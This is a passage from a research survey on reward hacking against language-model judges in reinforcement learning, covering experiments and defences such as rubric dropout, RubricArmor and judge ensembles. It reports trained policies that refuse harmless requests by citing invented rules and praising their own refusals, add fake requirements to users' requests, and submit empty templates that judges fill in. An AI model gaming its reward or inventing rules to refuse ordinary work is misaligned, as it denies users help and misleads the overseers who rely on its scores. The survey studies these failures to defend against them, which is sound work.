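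Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 other examples. They trained policies based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps. At points during training, the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts.

| Training judge | Alpha | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
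| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Fell after an early peak |
| 8B, long reasoning | 0.893 | Kept rising |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell after an early peak |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 0.860 | Between those for long and short reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 0.860 | Fell after an early peak |
| 4B, long reasoning | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8B, short reasoning | 0.799 | Fell after an early peak |

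Policies exploited the judge with the highest agreement, and three judges with an alpha of about 0.86 led to three different outcomes. The reward didn't show the difference either, since it rose close to the maximum of 9 with both kinds of judge.

More reasoning before the score brought higher agreement and better results with the reference judge. The 8B judge wrote an average of 43 tokens before its score in the short version, 200 in the medium one and 982 in the long one. Reasoning alone was not enough, though. When the researchers used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, the policies' reward rose quickly, but they improved only slightly according to the reference judge.

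Rubrics that the reference judge wrote for each prompt didn't replace reasoning. They raised the alpha of the original 14B model from 0.42 to 0.61, but added only 0.02 after fine-tuning, and policies still exploited the fine-tuned judge.

A drift penalty didn't help either. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths when training the Llama policy with the 14B non-reasoning judge, and all the runs ended in similar exploitation. They did not test the penalty with a reasoning judge.

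#### Judge size

Among judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the exploitation and allowed the reference judge's scores to peak higher, but policies exploited all four sizes, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The reference judge's scores also fell, though less severely, for policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar effect of size using known correct answers instead of a reference judge. The policy was a 0.5B model that solved grade-school math problems, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning or a reference answer. Wang set each threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training, then measured how many wrong answers the judge accepted.

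| Judge | Before training | Steps 101 to 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were more resistant, but the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters differed greatly, so a developer can't infer a judge's resistance from its size alone.

### A policy that refuses and approves its own refusals

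The reference judge's scores for policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. Liu and colleagues suspected that the policies had found an effective strategy, and inspected 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge.

In all of them, the policy refused a harmless request, cited a rule it had made up to prohibit that request, and added an assessment praising the refusal. In the case the paper prints in full, the reference judge's reasoning treats the invented rule as real and concludes that refusing was correct, so the judge gives the highest score to a response that is of no use to the user.

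The judges' instructions already required very low scores for answers written to manipulate the score. Liu and colleagues then rewrote the instructions to target this strategy, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, where the judge, prompts and format all differ from those used in training. GPT-4.1 compares each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. The next table gives the scores of two Llama 3.1 8B policies and some well-known models, where 50% means equal to the baseline.

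| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama policy, trained with choices between two answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama policy, trained with single scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

Only the policy trained with single scores refuses requests. The Qwen policies did worse on this benchmark, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models.

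The other Llama policy learned from an 8B reasoning judge that chose between two answers. This judge matched the reference judge's choices 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a version without reasoning. The policy trained against the version without reasoning exploited it in the usual way. The policy trained against the reasoning judge learned a different deception, adding requirements to the user's request that its own answer met so that the competing answer seemed to fall short. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these additions as the user's wishes. The scores above include a correction for style. Without it, this policy scored 99.2% on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts, far above o3.

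### Why the stronger judge missed it

The reasoning judges had learned to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning, so they may have copied its weaknesses too. Outputs that fool a reasoning judge would then probably fool the reference judge as well. This would explain why distillation and long reasoning mattered so much in the first table. A judge trained without distillation has flaws that the reference judge doesn't share, so when a policy exploits them, its scores from the reference judge fall.

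On this reading, the table partly shows which exploits the reference judge could detect, rather than which judges were safe. This is an inference, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the same strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which supplied no training data. The weakness seems to be common among judges, and imitation may have made it easier for the policy to find a weakness that the reference judge shares.

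This failure is worse for a developer than the ordinary kind. When the judge doesn't reason, the developer can see reference scores falling and stop training. With the reasoning judges, a developer who kept the version with the best reference score could have chosen a policy that refuses ordinary requests. The slow improvement before the sudden rise may have been real, but the study has no human ratings to confirm it.

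### A contrary result in creative writing

Seven months after that study, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) reported nearly the opposite result in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that chose the better of two stories. The policies wrote new pairs of stories throughout training and learned from the judges' choices through direct preference optimization. The reference judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on votes on Reddit stories. It gave its verdicts without reasoning and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

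At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the non-reasoning judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the non-reasoning judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of direct comparisons. Only five of the eight differences were clearly larger than zero.

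Further training could bring a judge closer to the reference judge but make it a worse reward. A 4B reasoning judge matched the reference on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, yet the 250-step version trained the better policy. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO on the verdicts alone, without distillation, and policies also exploited judges of that type in Liu and colleagues' experiment. In both studies, the winning judges also resembled the reference judge, which reasoned in Liu and colleagues' study but not in Raychev and colleagues'. If this resemblance helps a policy's tricks work on the reference judge, both results would follow, whatever the true effect of reasoning. Raychev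 and colleagues similarly suggest that preferences shared with the reference judge may have inflated the scores of the judges without reasoning.

The paper's other checks support this caution. A different model, Qwen3-235B, compared stories from the best policies of each kind on 80 prompts. It preferred those trained without reasoning in 42 cases, which is no clear difference. In one run with a high peak rating, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. Few readers would consider that good creative writing, but a judge that is shown only two stories at a time cannot detect the repetition.

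### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Reasoning judges with similar accuracy can produce very different policies when used as reward. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a model trained for judging. Their accuracy was almost the same on three standard tests, including HelpSteer3, where Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% and RRM-32B 74.7%. The researchers then trained a Qwen3-8B policy against each judge. Reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

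The judges differed in how often their written reasons were sound. For example, when a user is upset about a failed presentation, a judge may correctly prefer the comforting reply but give its clear bulleted list as the reason. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check whether each explanation contained the decisive reason. On HelpSteer3, the reasons were unsound in 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59.0% of RRM-32B's. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to add bulleted lists instead of comforting the user.

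The figure was 37.9% for gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge in Liu and colleagues' study. Turning on reasoning usually lowered it, from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 and from 44.8% to 34.9% for a 4B Qwen3 model, but raised it from 24.9% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Training a judge only to give correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues found that such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy to 75.5% but also raised the share of unsound reasons to 46.9%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, also found that the reasons got worse. When Lai and colleagues instead rewarded the judge only if both its verdict and its reasons were right, the share of unsound reasons fell to 29.2%. The policy trained against this judge averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained against the verdict-only judge.

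They also found that the share of verdicts that were right for sound reasons predicted a policy's results far better than accuracy did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 against 0.22 to 0.38. Much of that gap comes from the one policy that collapsed. Correlations calculated from the published scores for the other six policies show a smaller gap, 0.81 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.81, and six policies is a small sample. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote most of the model explanations that it used for checking, so "sound" partly means "similar to Gemini's reasons".

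### Checking against known answers

Researchers can measure exploitation without trusting another judge when tasks have known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used competition mathematics for this reason. The study trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge, which had no access to reference answers. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then declined, while its reward continued to rise.

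Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used known answers to test whether exploits carry over from one judge to another. A Qwen3-4B policy learned from its own verdicts on grade-school math problems, again without reference answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had other models judge the same answers, and the table shows how many of the wrong ones they accepted.

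| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

After training, the larger Qwen judge and the judges from other companies all accepted more wrong answers, although the policy had never been trained against them. Even a panel that had to be unanimous accepted more than half of the wrong answers. When Zhou used the panel as the reward, it accepted 73% of wrong answers by the end of training, and a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel accepted 85%. Scores from a reference judge or panel can therefore rise when the policy has not improved, on mathematics as well as on open-ended requests.

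These figures come from a setting that favours exploitation, because Zhou restricted the policy to short answers without step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. When the policy could reason, it answered correctly about 84% of the time, and the gap between the shares of accepted and correct answers was only about 9 percentage points.

#### When the judge forms its own answer

Zhou's experiments also suggest that the order of a judge's reasoning matters. When told to recompute the solution before judging, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When it had to write down its own final answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The policy's answer was visible in both cases. Zhou concludes that this answer had influenced the judge's supposedly independent calculation. Lack of ability does not explain the high error rate with the first instruction, because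 the model solves about 93% of these problems by itself.

A judge that solves the task independently and then compares answers accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. This limit is useful only if the judge can solve the task. In a programming test, a 1.7B judge became easier to fool when it wrote its own solution first. The method does not apply directly to the requests in Liu and colleagues' study, because refusals and stories have no single final answer to compare.

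A policy can also exploit a judge's ability to produce an answer. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a policy trained to propose scientific ideas, with a judge that compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper. The policy learned to submit an empty template. The judge filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched the abstract and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the training data, then rose to almost 1 by the eleventh. The researchers discovered the cause by reading answers that had received full marks.

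## What makes a judge harder to exploit

Comparing answers in both orders, controlling for length and leaving the question out of the judge's prompt each correct one known fault. Broader defences try to remove a judge's flaws before training, or change the reward so that the policy gains less from the flaws that remain. Researchers test these defences on fixed answers, which show whether a judge still accepts known exploits, or in training runs, which can also show whether the policy finds new ones. Training runs therefore give stronger evidence, but many studies are limited to one run per setting.

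### Retraining on known failures

After finding that judges accept openers such as "Thought process:", Zhao and colleagues trained judges to reject them. They started with 160,000 existing examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it wrong. A typical example is a statement that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations. They fine-tuned the Master-RM judges on all 180,000 examples.

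| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no retraining | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 160,000 examples (Multi-sub RM) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all 180,000 (Master-RM-7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, all 180,000 (Master-RM-32B) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, and the extra examples then nearly eliminated the remaining errors without a meaningful loss of agreement. The gain from the ordinary examples is surprising because Qwen2.5-72B, which labelled them, itself accepts two thirds of empty answers. Its verdicts on real answers were probably good enough to train a smaller model to compare answers properly. The retrained judges also used a different prompt from the original model, which may explain part of the gap between the first two rows.

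None of the ten test strings appeared in the 20,000 sentences, so a judge that learned from those English sentences and then rejected a lone colon or a Japanese word had generalized to some extent. But all ten strings lack content, so the test gives little evidence about how the judge handles wrong answers that make an argument, claim to be correct or cite an invented rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work also examine phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that signal self-checking.

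Retraining can also make a judge easier to exploit, as it did with R1-Distill-Verifier, so a developer needs to test a retrained judge separately on worthless answers.

These results come from testing judges on fixed answers. If they held up in training, a policy would be unlikely to learn to answer with just a colon, which the judge accepts 2.9% of the time, because real attempts would earn the reward more often on all but the hardest prompts.

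### Judges that output only a verdict

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the xVerify judges are so robust. The judges write no reasoning that a misleading answer could influence, and training on verdicts alone may teach a judge to ignore irrelevant features.

Their training run with xVerify-3B showed no exploitation. The policy reached 21.7% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% to 20.4% for the policies they trained on the same problems with the other reward systems. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, but it sent every answer it rejected to xVerify, so xVerify still had to judge worthless answers.

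In a harder test, Lyu and colleagues used the smaller xVerify-0.5B as the only reward in six of their runs with seeded patterns, and none of the policies exploited it. The judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, so even a pattern that made up 4% of a policy's answers would have been rewarded only about once every 24 steps. The runs were short and the policy was small, so the results don't rule out exploits that are harder to find.

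The output format alone probably does not explain xVerify's good result. The general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test also answered yes or no without reasoning, and several accepted most of the empty answers. The typed decision models described earlier don't write reasoning either, and they were more biased than ordinary judges. xVerify's training data may matter more than its output format. Researchers could test this by training the same model on the same examples with and without written reasoning.

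xVerify also misses some correct answers. Among correct answers to DeepScaleR problems that the rule-based checker had rejected, xVerify-3B accepted 65% and General-Verifier 80%. And because xVerify compares an answer with a reference, it can't grade open-ended tasks.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. If opening with a bulleted summary satisfies the criterion "well-organized" on one prompt, it will probably do so on every prompt and at every training step. As a remedy, *Rubric Dropout* tests leaving a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each step. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers to a prompt, so that their rewards are comparable. The judge still grades on the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds almost no computation.

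Suppose the program drops each criterion with probability f. An answer's average lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − f, which makes no difference once GRPO has normalized the rewards. The method instead adds noise to the lead:

variance = f(1 − f) × sum of (each criterion's contribution to the lead)²

For example, two answers might both lead their group by 1 point, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 0.25 each. If f is 50%, the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.25 for the second. Tricks that satisfy a single criterion therefore get a less reliable reward. The paper presents this as a motivation for the method, not as an established explanation of its effect.

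The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policies on benchmarks with different prompts and rubrics. The medical benchmark was the hard part of HealthBench, and the science benchmark was ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. The table shows the reference judge's scores in percent.

| Policy and domain | Peak, no dropout | Steps 400–600, no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
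|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the 8B policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Late in training, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit that Claude denied on 29.5% of criteria, down from 37.3%.

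The gains in medicine are hard to distinguish from chance, because almost every figure comes from a single run. The researchers trained the 4B medical policy twice with half of the criteria dropped, and the runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1. The table contains the better run, while the worse one did not improve on training without dropout. The gains in science are larger, and no setting in the table did worse than training without dropout, so the method probably helps somewhat. In a further medical run, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

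Rubrics often contain duplicate criteria. If the program drops each of two duplicates half the time, it removes both in only a quarter of steps. A variant called Block Dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. But in the one setting with two runs of each kind, the better run with ordinary dropout (26.2) beat both runs with Block Dropout (25.1 and 25.9).

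Dropout may be less effective against long answers that mention everything, which the medical policies described earlier had learned to write. Such answers gain a little on many criteria, so by the variance formula, dropout adds relatively little noise to their reward. Dropout also can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Other changes during training

A length penalty is another simple option. In *Judging the Judges*, 42.9% of the medical answers from a model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached a 4,000-character limit. Adding the penalty lowered that share to 0.2% and raised the HealthBench score from 0.296 to 0.314. The test cut off long answers, so part of the gain may come from more answers being complete.

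*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school mathematics using a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, which the policy soon learned to fool with surplus brackets and HTML tags. A drift penalty prevented excessive exploitation, as did gradient regularization, which steers training away from solutions where small changes to the policy change the reward sharply. Gradient regularization led to better final accuracy than the drift penalty, and a weaker judge with it gave the same result as a stronger judge without it. However, the paper warns that gradient regularization could even cause exploitation with some rewards, and drift penalties failed to prevent exploitation in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

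Developers can also keep training the judge as the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives WebRL (2024) as an example. WebRL trains its reward model on the policy's recent attempts, so the training data can include new exploits. But the judge learns to reject an exploit only if the examples of it are labeled correctly. If another model supplies the labels, the judge will keep rewarding any exploit that model mislabels. The survey describes keeping a judge robust under sustained training as an open challenge.

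The survey also describes ProRe (2025), a system that checks the state of the software directly instead of relying on a record of what the agent did. This made the reward more accurate and raised the agents' success rates. It should also make the judge harder to sway with persuasive text, but it works only where there is a state to inspect.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout takes the rubric as given. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, instead search for gaps in a generated rubric before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats four steps:

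1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion despite a serious fault.
2. A rubric judge grades the answer. If it gives full marks, a quality judge checks that the fault is real and serious.
3. A repairer revises the rubric so that this answer loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the fault and preserves the other valid criteria.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change. For the example answer that places Paris in Asia, the repaired rubric includes the missing check.

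Yang and colleagues first tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one is known to be better. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, a judge chose correctly 70.1% of the time with the original rubrics, 77.1% with the repaired rubrics and 74.0% with the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to include a fault. Writing a specific bad answer and confirming its fault therefore seems to matter. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, averaging 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, up from 4.4.

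They then generated rubrics for 2,000 user requests and trained three policies with GRPO. The table shows the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval in percent, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Policy | Before training | Original rubrics | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

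RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, but leads of one or two points over the best competitor could be chance with 805 instructions. Yang and colleagues regard its lead after correcting for length and style as indirect evidence of less exploitation. A more direct test would compare the reward with a reference judge's scores throughout training, as *Rubric Dropout* does.

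In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acted as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault that it doesn't detect would probably remain in the rubric. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the revised criteria.

### Combining judges

If judges made different mistakes, an exploit that worked on one would fail on the others. *Judging the Judges* tests this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on medical rubrics with one or two judges.

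| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| Average of Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 |
| Average of Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging the two ratings did worse than using DeepSeek alone. The improvement came from dropping answers whose ratings differed by more than about a third of the scale. The program gives such an answer the mean reward of its group, so its advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. With Gemini and DeepSeek, this affected about 5% of the answers.

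Weighting each judge's rating by 1 / (1 + variance of the rating) gives a judge less influence when it spreads its probability over several ratings. Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4 and another splits it evenly between 2 and 4, for an average of 3. Their weights are 1 and 0.5, so the combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or 3.67, compared with 3.5 without weighting.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, which could have favoured the pair that includes it. But a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone scored only 0.296 on a subset of the benchmark, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain. On GPQA-Diamond, which needs no judge, the policy trained with the best pair scored 41.2% and the one trained with the best single judge scored 40.6%, a difference of about one question.

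#### Shared errors

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share, so dropping disputed answers doesn't remove such errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly judges' errors correlate on RewardBench, a set of better and worse answers. Errors by leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as errors by different Gemini models (0.40).

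A standard approximation converts this correlation, r, into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For six judges and r = 0.42, this formula gives 6 / 3.1, or about 1.9 effective votes, close to the paper's figure of 1.88. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the number above 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4. Adding five open-weight judges, whose errors differed more, raised the paper's figure to 3.83. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports about two effective votes for a panel of nine.

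Training probably makes the problem worse, because answers that fool every judge earn the highest reward, as happened with Zhou's unanimous panel.

Shared errors can also make a policy stop giving correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two policies to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges had no reference answers, and the researchers made them strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At this setting, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

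After training with any one of four such judges, the Llama policy refused to name 89% to 98% of the capitals of former states that it could name before training, although the training set had no questions about these capitals. After training with a majority vote of five judges, the two policies refused 85% and 95%, because the judges had mostly rejected the same answers. The loss was not visible in overall accuracy or the share of refusals.

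Yue and Vance also tried a reward without a judge. They sampled many answers from the untrained policy and rewarded it for giving the most common one, or for abstaining when the samples disagreed. On average, this scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the answer key, and the policies refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. Because the target is set before training, persuasive wording can't change it. But the method needs short answers that a program can compare, and it can't correct mistakes that the policy makes consistently.

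### Evidence and cost

These defences address different failures, so a developer could use several of them together.

| Defence | Failure addressed | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on truncated answers (Master-RM) | Acceptance of empty answers | Fixed answers: 0.1% accepted on average | 20,000 extra examples and one round of fine-tuning |
| Verdict-only judge (xVerify) | Acceptance of worthless answers | Seven training runs without exploitation | Needs reference answers; misses some correct answers |
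| *Rubric Dropout* | Tricks that satisfy one criterion | Training runs, mostly one per setting: smaller decline, especially in science | Almost none |
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | Better choices between fixed answers; small gains in training | Several rounds of model calls per rubric, before training |
| Two judges, disputed answers dropped | Errors that only one judge makes | Training runs: higher score in medicine, almost no change in science | A second judge for every answer |
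| Judge trained alongside the policy | Exploits that appear during training | Used in WebRL; robustness still an open problem | New labels and repeated retraining |
| Target from the policy's own earlier answers | Errors by the judge | Training runs on short factual questions: close to the answer key | Many samples per question, before training |
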